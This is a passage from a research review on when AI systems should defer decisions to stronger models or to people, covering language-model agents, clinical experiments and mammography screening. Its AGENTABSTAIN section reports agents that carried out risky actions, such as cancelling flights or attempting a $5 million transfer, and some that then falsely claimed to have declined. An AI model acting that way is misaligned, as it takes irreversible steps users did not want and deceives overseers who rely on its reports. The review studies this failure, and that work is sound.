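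Sampling many models of the illness also mattered in the first HIV study, where SLTD's reward fell from 14.8 to 9.3 when it used a single sampled model. The change made little difference on the artificial task or in the diabetes simulator.

No clinician took part in these experiments. The diabetes "expert" was a policy that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning and that sometimes acted at random. In the first HIV study, the expert was a second-line therapy from medical guidelines. In SLTD, the researchers assumed that this expert was available at every step and followed its policy exactly. They estimated the HIV rewards from past records, and no patient received treatment under the combined policy.

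### Passing uncertain steps to a larger model

An agent based on a language model seldom has a model of its environment that it could use to compute values backwards. The ReDAct system of Piatrashyn and colleagues relies on the small model's uncertainty about its next action. The small model first writes out its reasoning and then names an action. For an action of *L* tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, ReDAct computes

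$$U=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the small model gave to the *i*-th token. Piatrashyn and colleagues call this perplexity, although strictly it is the logarithm of perplexity. If every token had a probability of 0.9, *U* would be 0.11, and at 0.5 it would be 0.69. When *U* is above a threshold, the larger model reasons afresh and chooses that one action. The small model then carries on.

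To check whether this signal identifies wrong steps, the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge 2,411 steps that a small model had taken in the household simulation ALFWorld. GPT-5.2 marked 856 of them as wrong, for example because the agent kept returning to the same room. A wrong step had a higher *U* than a correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a random signal. Uncertainty in the small model's written reasoning was less informative, at 62%.

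ReDAct then attempted 400 ALFWorld tasks, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one:

| Who chooses the actions | Success rate | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Large model takes over at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Large model takes over at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

ReDAct matched the large model at roughly a third of the cost by passing it only about 15% of steps. But handing over steps at random produced 70% of the improvement. Choosing the uncertain steps raised the success rate by another 3.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance, since the two success rates had standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.6 points. The evidence for the uncertainty signal is stronger across all the experiments, because it beat random handovers for every pair of models in both environments.

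In MiniGrid, the other environment, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On its own, the same small model succeeded in 85.5% of these tasks. Its success rate rose to 93.0% with random handovers and 95.0% with handovers at steps where it was uncertain. GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%, so ReDAct did not match it here.

Handovers in ALFWorld became much more frequent late in a run, which is less encouraging for tasks with irreversible actions. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model grows more uncertain as it gets deeper into a poor course of action. Selection may also contribute, since easy tasks end early and only the difficult ones reach the later steps. A late handover often still works in a simulated house, but it would not help after an agent had deleted the only good copy of a clinic's records.

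### Thresholds calibrated on whole tasks

*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) uses the same measure of uncertainty but sets the threshold according to the results of whole tasks. The small model runs on a local device and the large one in the cloud. A probe, a small classifier that reads the local model's internal state, ends the reasoning early once the intended action seems to have settled. The system therefore needs two thresholds, one for ending the reasoning and one for handing over to the large model.

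The researchers run the complete system on calibration tasks with each of about 20 pairs of thresholds. They accept a pair only if statistical tests rule out both a success rate below a chosen floor *R*<sub>min</sub> and a handover rate above a budget *C*<sub>max</sub>. If *k* of *N* tasks succeed and the average share of steps handed over is *c̄*, which must be below the budget, the two tests compute

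$$p_{\text{success}}=\Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(N,R_{\min})\ge k\big],\qquad p_{\text{handover}}=e^{-2N(C_{\max}-\bar c)^2}$$

To keep the overall failure probability to 10% with 20 pairs, both numbers must be at most 0.10/20 = 0.005. In a household-robot simulation with 150 calibration tasks, a success floor of 52% and a handover budget of 70%, a pair would need at least 95 successes (63%) and an average handover rate of at most about 57%.

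The calibration runs already include handovers, so this procedure avoids a weakness of ReDAct, whose threshold came from runs of the small model alone. However, the guarantee covers only the average over similar tasks and does not ensure that a handover comes early enough in a particular one. The accuracy floors were also modest. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two passages, the system had to answer only 22% correctly.

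The programming problems in the benchmarks each had only one step, so HotpotQA (up to seven steps) and the household simulation (up to six) are better tests of deferral in the middle of a task. The system succeeded more often on both than a version that always reasoned at full length and had a calibrated handover threshold. It also used 64% fewer reasoning tokens than that version in the household simulation.

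Farzaneh and Simeone suggest that long reasoning can make a small model overconfident in a poor action. Its perplexity then falls below the threshold, and the system keeps a step it should have handed over. If they are right, longer reasoning can improve some actions while making the handover rule less reliable.

### How long to wait for more evidence

A system can also defer while it is still writing an answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal stopping problem. After each token, the system updates *b*, its estimate of the probability that the small model's finished answer will be right. It then compares the expected cost of calling the larger model now with that of writing another token and deciding again.

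In Shaikh's simulation, an answer has 40 tokens and the larger model is right 90% of the time. The penalty is 1 for an error, 0.002 for each token and 0.15 for calling the larger model. At the last token, the system should call the larger model if *b* is below 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Before that, the threshold is only between 0.02 and 0.08, because one more token adds little penalty and may resolve the uncertainty.

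A short-sighted rule that compares only calling the larger model now with finishing the answer has a threshold of 0.83 at the first token. The belief starts at 0.60, so this rule called the larger model on 62% of questions after one token. It reached 93.4% accuracy with compute use of 0.129 per question. The optimal stopping rule reached 96.0% with compute use of 0.111, but a constant threshold tuned by trial reached 95.8% with the same compute use.

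In this simulation, the larger model is right 90% of the time no matter how late the call comes. A late call wastes some tokens but never makes the problem harder to solve. The simulation therefore tests the value of waiting for evidence but leaves out the main danger of waiting in medicine, which is that the patient may get worse.

Shaikh then tested early handovers on 257 programming tasks with two real models, using a constant threshold instead of the optimal rule. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the larger one 80.9%. The combined system solved 74.7% and handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Handing over a random 37% would have solved about 69.2% on average. As with ReDAct, more than half of the improvement therefore came from using the larger model more.

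Deferring mid-task mainly saved computation. A system that finished every answer before deciding whether to defer needed 43% more tokens to solve about 75% of tasks. This comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although the larger model has more than four times as many parameters. Early handovers also rely on weaker evidence. At the start of an answer, the belief was little better than chance at predicting whether the answer would succeed, and it was most informative at the end.

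The assumption that the larger model is equally accurate on everything is also false for the programming tasks. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, or 56%. A handover rule based on its overall accuracy of 81% would overestimate its accuracy on the tasks where handing over could help.

Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, study a model that listens to an emergency crew talking to a patient and can suggest a diagnosis at any time. An earlier suggestion is more useful but more likely to be wrong. The paper uses "deferring" to mean waiting for more of the conversation, not passing the decision to someone else.

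The training data contain the final diagnosis but not the moment when it became justified. Ge and colleagues estimate this moment by having a model diagnose each partial conversation eight times. They take the earliest point after the opening exchanges from which at least 75% of the diagnoses are correct at every later stage. The model first learns by imitation to answer "wait" before this point and to give the diagnosis after it. Reinforcement learning then scores its choices over the whole conversation on whether they are timely, whether the first diagnosis is correct and whether later diagnoses stay correct.

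The accuracy score gives 1 point for a correct first diagnosis, −4.5 for a wrong one and −1.5 for never giving one. On this score alone, the model should eventually commit to a diagnosis only if it has at least a 55% chance of being right.

The effect of this training is clearest in a comparison with a model that learned from complete conversations and committed as soon as its confidence passed 0.5. These are the results on 60 transcribed emergency simulations:

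| Training | First diagnosis correct | Wrong or withdrawn from the first diagnosis on |
|---|---|---|
| Complete conversations, fixed confidence threshold | 51.1% | 26.9% |
| Imitating the "wait" and diagnosis labels | 74.4% | 22.5% |
| The same, then rewards for the whole conversation | 76.7% | 16.4% |

The model with the fixed threshold was right 75.0% of the time when given the whole conversation, so its main problem was diagnosing too early. Most of the improvement in first diagnoses came from learning when to wait. The rewards for the whole conversation mainly helped the model stay correct after its first diagnosis. The final model gave its first diagnosis after 22% of the conversation on average. On a second dataset, of doctor-patient interviews, its first diagnosis was right only 51.2% of the time.

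Ge and colleagues also asked an emergency medical technician to review the 60 simulations. The technician rated the model's behaviour as helpful in 35 cases, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. Wrong diagnoses were the most common reason for a neutral or harmful rating, but 14 of those 25 ratings concerned bad timing, a missing diagnosis or a diagnosis that later changed. The technician knew the correct diagnosis when rating the simulations, and the study did not test whether the suggestions would have changed anyone's treatment.

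### Confidence over the course of a task

All these rules depend on a measure of uncertainty that stays meaningful as the task goes on. Lin and colleagues examined the simplest measure, the agent's own stated confidence. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each. At every step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. For comparison, the researchers fitted a forecast that used only the current step number.

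| Forecast of success | Calibration error | Mean squared error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated probability | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Stated probability after recalibration | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

AUROC here measures how well a forecast separates moments in successful runs from moments in failed ones. The agent's statements started at a disadvantage because the researchers had fitted the step-number forecast to known outcomes. Recalibrating the statements removed this disadvantage and brought their calibration error below that of the step-number forecast. But the mean squared error was then practically the same for both, so the statements added little to what the step number could provide.

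Lin and colleagues also warn against a baseline that uses the total number of steps in a run, because a system that has to decide during a task can't know that total yet. The baseline's AUROC was 0.645, higher than that of the stated probability, because long runs tended to fail. Of the runs that ended after three steps, 77% succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit of six.

Averaging over all steps can also hide serious errors. Suppose an agent estimates a 70% chance of success at an early step in some runs and at a late step in an equal number of others. If 85% of the first group and 55% of the second succeed, the average is 70% and the agent looks perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 65%, it would continue in both groups, although it is overconfident in the second and should hand over.

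Lin and colleagues found this kind of pattern on HotpotQA, where the agent was underconfident in the middle of its runs and overconfident in the last quarter. They used four models in all and extended the tests to ALFWorld tasks of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently beat the step counter there either, and pooling the steps again hid late overconfidence. They limit these conclusions to the models and tasks they tested.

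Handing over more cautiously does not always help, because some failures look like successes. Shaikh simulated this by giving some wrong answers the same signals as right ones. Disguising 30% of the wrong answers this way reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. It also reduced the handover rate from 47% to 37%, even though the system needed more help.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

An agent may also have all the information it needs and still act when it shouldn't. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. Each pair consists of a task the agent should complete and a copy with one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a contradictory instruction, a missing tool or a record that conflicts with another. On the changed copy, the agent should decline or ask for clarification before doing anything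 critical.

An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. One that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The average score was 45.7%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5%. Agents acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the others. Succeeding at the first task of a pair did not make an agent more likely to hold back in the second. More recent models may do better, but in the model families that Liu and colleagues compared, improvement at completing tasks did not reliably come with improvement at holding back.

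When an agent should have held back, its run ended in one of four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without declining | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

In the 115 runs in the last row, a person who read only the agent's final message would believe that nothing had happened. This occurred in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's runs and 8.6% of GPT-5.2's, counting only runs in which the task called for changing something, such as sending money or deleting a file. A log of the agent's actions would show the contradiction, so an operator shouldn't rely on the agent's own report.

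In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed this out. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. An agent should check everything that could stop the task before it does anything irreversible, even though each action may look reasonable as the next step in the user's instructions.

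Missing information explains only some of these failures. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent went ahead even though a tool had already returned the decisive information. The stakes made no measurable difference. Agents declined in 63.0% of tasks that would change something and in 62.0% of tasks that only asked for a report.

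Language models generated the tasks, and another language model judged the agents' final messages. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and considered 94% to 98% of them well designed. Nobody answered when an agent asked for clarification, so the experiment measures whether agents stop in time but not how much a handover would have helped.

### Which experiments tested a sequence gate

A single-step gate repeated throughout a task is still a single-step gate, not a sequence gate, even if the designer chose its threshold by looking at whole tasks.

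| Experiment | What the decision depends on | Kind of gate |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Value of the rest of the treatment with and without a handover now | Sequence gate |
| Shaikh, simulation | Expected cost of calling now or writing on | Sequence gate, but a late call never makes the problem harder |
| Shaikh, programming tasks | Whether the forecast for the finished answer is below a constant threshold | Forecasts the outcome without weighing the value of waiting |
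| Piatrashyn and colleagues | Uncertainty about the next action | Repeated single-step gate |
| Farzaneh and Simeone | Uncertainty about the next action, with thresholds calibrated on whole tasks | Repeated single-step gate |
| Ge and colleagues | A policy trained with rewards for the whole conversation | Learns to look ahead, but does not hand over |
| Liu and colleagues | The agent's own judgement | No separate gate |

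Lin and colleagues measured forecasts of success but did not use them to trigger handovers. A gate that decides during a task whether to hand over needs an estimate of how much handing over would improve the outcome, and such forecasts alone do not provide one.

The best evidence that looking ahead improves handovers therefore comes from simulated patients and old HIV records, with a modelled expert. For language-model agents, a direct test would compare a sequence gate with a single-step gate on the same tasks, including some with irreversible actions, and allow both the same number of handovers. Without that limit, a gate could appear better because it called the stronger model more often.

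## Experiments with people who receive the deferred cases

Simulations that replay people's stored answers are accurate only if people decide deferred cases as they would with no AI involved. A few experiments have tested this assumption by telling people that a model has deferred and recording what they decide.

### A message beside a photograph

Bondi, Koster and colleagues ran the first direct test in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), using pictures from motion-triggered camera traps in the Serengeti. About seven in ten pictures show no animal, because heat or wind triggered the camera. On past data, the model was 97.2% accurate and an individual volunteer 96.1%, and deferring 1% of the pictures made the combination more accurate than either alone.

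The researchers then gave 80 deferred pictures to each of 198 online participants, who judged whether an animal was present. The model was right on half of these pictures. Each participant saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both.

Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they learned only that the model had deferred. Across all four conditions, showing the deferral message raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, while showing the model's prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. All three differences are statistically significant.

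Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral message made people concentrate harder, but they did not record how long anyone spent on a picture. They have better evidence about the effect of showing the model's prediction. Compared with no message, a prediction on its own raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where the model was wrong. The gain was smaller because people already tended to agree with the model's correct labels without seeing them.

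The harm depends on how often the model is right about the cases it defers. Outside the experiment, it was right on 57.7% of them. If the same two effects held, the harm from showing its predictions would be 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 points in the experiment, and showing them would start to help if the model were right on more than 63% of deferred cases. Professionals also have trouble combining AI predictions with their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information.

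In the wildlife experiment, a simulation based on people's unprompted answers would have slightly underestimated the team's performance. Bondi and colleagues doubt that this result carries over to other datasets or to people with more expertise. The "no message" condition was part of a session in which participants had learned about the AI and practised with it, so the experiment had no baseline entirely free of AI.

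### Clinicians who see only some of the predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, included such a baseline. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a serious breathing problem. Three common causes are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics, heart failure, treated with diuretics, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, so each case requires three separate decisions.

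Each clinician treated nine of the 45 patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see scores with some withheld. A message that the model "defers to you" replaced each withheld score, while the patient's other scores stayed visible. Before starting, the second group had to confirm that a deferral implied nothing about whether the patient had the condition.

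The rejector worked from the patients' known diagnoses. It withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, about nine in ten of them wrong. The table shows how clinicians did on those 28, with an asterisk where a result differs significantly from the one without AI:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | These predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
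| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44%* | 21% |

Wrong predictions clearly made treatment worse. When the model deferred instead, accuracy was 7 points below the baseline. This difference could be due to chance, but the data don't show that accuracy fully recovered. The researchers compared each AI group only with the baseline, so they didn't test whether 55% is significantly better than 50%.

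Deferral restored only part of the lost treatment accuracy because it reduced unneeded treatment but not missed treatment. At the rates in the table, clinicians judging 100 conditions that need treatment and 100 that don't would make 71 errors without AI, 96 with the wrong predictions and 83 with deferral. Compared with the wrong predictions, deferral would prevent 14 unneeded treatments and add one missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

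The evidence for undertreatment comes from the treatment decisions, but the researchers had registered diagnostic accuracy as the primary outcome, and it recovered almost completely, to 62%. Like missed treatments, missed diagnoses rose, from 39% to 46%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

Deferral also looks better when we count the other 107 predictions, which were 91% accurate and which both groups saw. On those conditions, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those who sometimes saw a deferral. Weighting the two sets by size gives overall accuracies of about 73%, 75% and 77%. Deferral had the highest average accuracy of the three arrangements in this experiment, but the extra omissions fell on the patients whose conditions the model had deferred.

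Experience with AI seemed to matter. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher with deferral than without AI. Among the 78 who had used one, it was 2 points higher, and their accuracy returned to its baseline of 61%. Length of training made little difference. The rate rose 11 points for physicians and 10 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The study was too small to test these subgroups formally. The clinicians with AI experience were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians, so experience itself may not be the cause.

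### How a clinician might read silence

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the visible scores may have drawn their attention to other conditions. If the screen shows heart failure as likely and gives no score for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily, and a clinician may stop looking once it explains the symptoms.

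The results don't show which explanation is right. Clinicians who read the model's silence as "no" should also give fewer unneeded treatments, but the rate of unneeded treatment stayed at its baseline. The rate of wrongly diagnosed conditions did fall, from a baseline of 28% to 21%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. The remedy also depends on the explanation. A clearer message might fix a misreading, while hiding all three scores whenever the model defers on one would remove the imbalance in attention.

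In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 2,000 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Working without AI, they were right on 68.9% of all statements and about 64% of those on which the AI, GPT-4o, was unsure. In another condition, the system decided the statements on which the AI was confident and gave people only the rest, without showing them any predictions. Their accuracy was again consistent with 64%. In this task, simulating deferral from people's unaided answers would have worked well, as long as the simulation used their answers to statements on which the AI was unsure.

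The fact-checkers and the people looking for animals answered one yes-or-no question per case. The clinicians answered three, with some of the model's answers still on the screen. That may be why withholding the model's answers did no harm in the first two experiments but did in the third, though the participants, tasks and stakes also differed.

Another option is to ask for the person's judgement first. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an experiment by Noti and Chen on assessing the risk of defendants awaiting trial. Their system collected a person's initial estimate and showed the algorithm's score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's estimate. People made better predictions this way than when the system always showed the score. Nobody has tried this with the respiratory cases, where it would at least make clinicians consider all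 three conditions before they saw any gap.

The clinical study has further limits. Clinicians may be more careful with a real patient than in a 20-minute online survey. They all did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected comparisons with the baseline. The experiment also isolates how clinicians react to a nearly ideal rejector. In a hospital, the rejector wouldn't know the diagnoses, so it would withhold more correct predictions and let more wrong ones through.

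### When most deferred cases have the same answer

The mix of cases a rejector sends can also affect the people who receive them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) first showed how skewed that mix can become. Only about 3% of the training images in a set of chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. When three standard methods deferred 10% of all new images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

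The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, a second saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth. Accuracy on the smooth galaxies was 72% in the balanced group, 62% in the mostly smooth group and 79% in the mostly non-smooth group. The same happened with non-smooth galaxies, so accuracy on each kind was lowest when that kind was most common. Overall, the balanced group was right 75% of the time and the other two 65% and 66%.

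This is the opposite of a well-known problem in airport security, where screeners tend to miss rare dangerous objects. The galaxy sorters seem to have expected a more even split. In the group where 90% of galaxies were smooth, people's accuracy implies that they labelled at most 66% of them smooth. In both unbalanced groups, when people switched answers after a long run of identical ones, they were wrong more often than when they switched after a short run. Pesenti and colleagues tentatively explain this by comparing the sorters to students who doubt a correct answer because they have just ticked "B" five times.

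The participants had no astronomical training and received no feedback, and the researchers had removed the most ambiguous pictures. A radiologist who knows how rare a collapsed lung is, and learns how past cases turned out, may react differently. Pesenti and colleagues suggest an easy precaution, telling people what mix of cases to expect, but they did not test it.

An experiment by Hemmer and colleagues was more encouraging. According to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. But a good rejector picks cases that suit people, so better scores on delegated cases don't necessarily mean people worked better.

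### Workload, attention and skill

Removing the easy cases reduces the work by less than it reduces the number of cases. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, AI marked 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds reading each of these and 67 seconds reading each of the others. Removing the examinations marked normal would cut total reading time by about 43% and raise the average time per examination from 51 to 67 seconds.

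The idea that people tire faster when they get mostly hard cases is still largely an assumption. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) trains a system on the premise that only deferred cases tire the expert, but its experts are simulated. The data on real people are mixed. Pesenti and colleagues found no decline across 150 galaxies, even in the unbalanced groups. Mou and colleagues found nine people in an image-labelling project who had passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions. They selected these nine because of the decline, so the result doesn't show how common such declines are.

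Attention may be less of a problem with deferral than with constant advice. Harvard D3 describes a field experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters reviewed résumés with AI help. Those with a less accurate AI were less likely to accept its choice without thinking. A person who receives a deferred case without a prediction has no AI choice to accept. In the fact-checking experiment, people who could see the AI's assessment spent about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those where it was most unsure, so they already spent more time on the deferred statements.

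None of these deferral experiments lasted long enough for loss of skill to appear. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of such loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the endoscopists' centres introduced an AI detection aid. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or the season could explain part of the drop. The aid advised doctors on cases they still handled themselves. A system that decides all the easy cases would deprive people of practice in a different way, and its effect on their skill is unknown.

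### Setting the threshold for the person who will decide

The optimal rejector compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's, so it requires an estimate of how accurate the expert is when cases are deferred. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases with two possible labels, and its calibrated confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. In old records, made without AI, the expert was right on 85% of cases at every level of the model's confidence. If consulting the expert carries no penalty, the system should defer whenever the model's confidence is below 85%.

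Now suppose that the expert is right on only 78% of cases that arrive as deferrals, a drop of 7 points like the one in the clinicians' treatment accuracy:

| | Threshold | Cases deferred | Expert's accuracy on them | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from old records | 85% | 700 | 85% | 128 |
| Actual result | 85% | 700 | 78% | 177 |
| Result with corrected threshold | 78% | 560 | 78% | 172 |

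The best threshold falls to 78%. This spares the expert 140 cases but prevents only 5 of the 49 errors that the simulation failed to predict. To prevent more, the designers would have to improve the handover itself, for instance by changing what the expert sees.

Accuracy is also too coarse a measure if one kind of error is worse than the other. If half the deferred conditions need treatment and an omission is three times as bad as an unneeded treatment, the clinicians' treatment error rates give an expected loss per decision of (3 × 0.31 + 0.40)/2 = 0.67 without AI and (3 × 0.42 + 0.41)/2 = 0.84 with deferral, an increase of 26%. If both errors count the same, the increase is 17%. A rejector that uses only accuracy would therefore underestimate how much worse the clinicians' decisions become.

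The threshold can in turn affect the expert's accuracy. Suppose that accuracy starts at 85% and drops by one point for every 100 cases deferred, because the work is tiring. Comparing the model and the expert on each case alone would put the threshold at 79%, where the two are equally accurate. But a threshold of 75% gives the fewest total errors, with 500 cases deferred and the expert right on 80% of them. The model should then keep a case on which it is 77% confident, even though the expert is more likely to get it right, because one more deferral would make the expert slightly less accurate on all the others.

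## Deferral in breast cancer screening

In breast cancer screening, deferral has moved from simulations with old mammograms to a randomised trial and routine use. Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each examination, and doubtful cases go to a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. More than 99% of screening examinations show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy women. An AI that reliably recognised even half of the normal examinations could save them a lot of work.

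### Simulations with old mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used about 1.2 million examinations from eight German screening sites to develop and test an AI. It gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and classifies the examination as normal if the score is below a lower threshold or suspicious if it is above an upper one. The suspicious classification works as a safety net for cancers a radiologist might overlook. The radiologist decides the examinations that score between the two thresholds.

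The results below come from two sites whose data were not used to train the AI. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or system detects.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| The AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI performed worse than the radiologist overall, but the two together performed better than either alone because the AI decided only the cases it could classify well. It correctly cleared 63% of examinations. At the most cautious threshold, it cleared 44.5%, and the combination's sensitivity rose to 93.3% while its specificity fell to 91.0%.

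Suppose 100,000 women attend and 600 of them have a cancer that double reading would find. At the rates in the table, the combination would find about 16 more of these cancers than one radiologist and raise about 900 fewer false alarms. But the programme would not find 16 more cancers than it does now, because double reading had already found every cancer in the data. Leibig and colleagues left out interval cancers, which are found between screenings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme for 2011 to 2016, when screening detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers. At that rate, a radiologist who finds 87% of the cancers that double reading finds would find a little over 60% of all cancers.

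The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision and would read the remaining examinations as they had years earlier without AI. The second assumption is doubtful because clinicians in the respiratory-failure experiment left more conditions untreated when a model deferred to them.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, based the deferral rule partly on the clinician's track record. Their system, CoDoC, works with an already trained AI that it cannot change. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, but not the image.

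Take a score *z* at which the AI would call an examination normal. Deferring helps if the clinician would recall a woman who has cancer, and does harm if the clinician would recall a healthy one. With a weight λ on sensitivity and 1 − λ on specificity, the advantage of deferring is

$$A(z)=\lambda\,f(z,\text{recall}\mid\text{cancer})-(1-\lambda)\,f(z,\text{recall}\mid\text{no cancer})$$

where *f* measures how often that score and a clinician's recall occur together in each group of women. CoDoC defers when *A*(*z*) is positive. At scores where the AI would recall the woman, the rule uses the clinician's "normal" opinions instead and the signs are reversed. Few women with cancer have any particular score, so CoDoC smooths the frequencies over neighbouring scores. Compared with simply searching for the best thresholds, as Leibig and colleagues had done, smoothing helped when there were fewer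 than about 1,000 past cases to learn from and made almost no difference with large datasets.

The main test used examinations of 25,856 British women. Double reading, with a third opinion where needed, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC deferred to that process, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and the average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the change as 25% fewer false positives, though the two specificities imply about 20%. Sensitivity is lower here than in the German simulation partly because the researchers counted every cancer confirmed within 39 months, including those the readers had missed.

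CoDoC can help only if the clinician is better than the AI on cases the score can pick out. The researchers also tested five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. For the two best systems, even a very flexible deferral rule fitted directly to the test cases could hardly improve on the AI alone.

CoDoC's results are also based on opinions that clinicians gave without knowing that a machine would take some of their cases. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the research "purely theoretical" and note that it was not done in clinics.

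### PRAIM: the German programme

In the PRAIM study, working clinics used a version of the German approach. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara supplied the AI, had funded the study by Leibig and colleagues, and employed some of the researchers on both studies.

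The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, close to the 60% its designers had aimed for when they set the threshold on older data. Radiologists still read and judged every tagged examination, but they could see the tag in their list of cases and read those examinations faster. The safety net also left the decision to them. It warned them and marked the suspicious region only after they had judged an examination to be unsuspicious.

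Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net worked like this:

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The AI's score triggered the safety net | 3,959 |
| The radiologist saw nothing suspicious, so the warning appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the warnings, whereas the simulation had assumed they would accept them all. The 204 cancers made up 12% of all those found in the AI group. Some of the 1,156 rejected warnings may also have pointed to real cancers, but only follow-up can show whether they did.

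The "normal" tag was sometimes wrong too. Radiologists sent 8,032 of the AI group's normal-tagged examinations to a consensus meeting, and 20 of the women examined turned out to have cancer. If the AI had made the final decision, screening would have missed all 20.

### Who chose to use the AI

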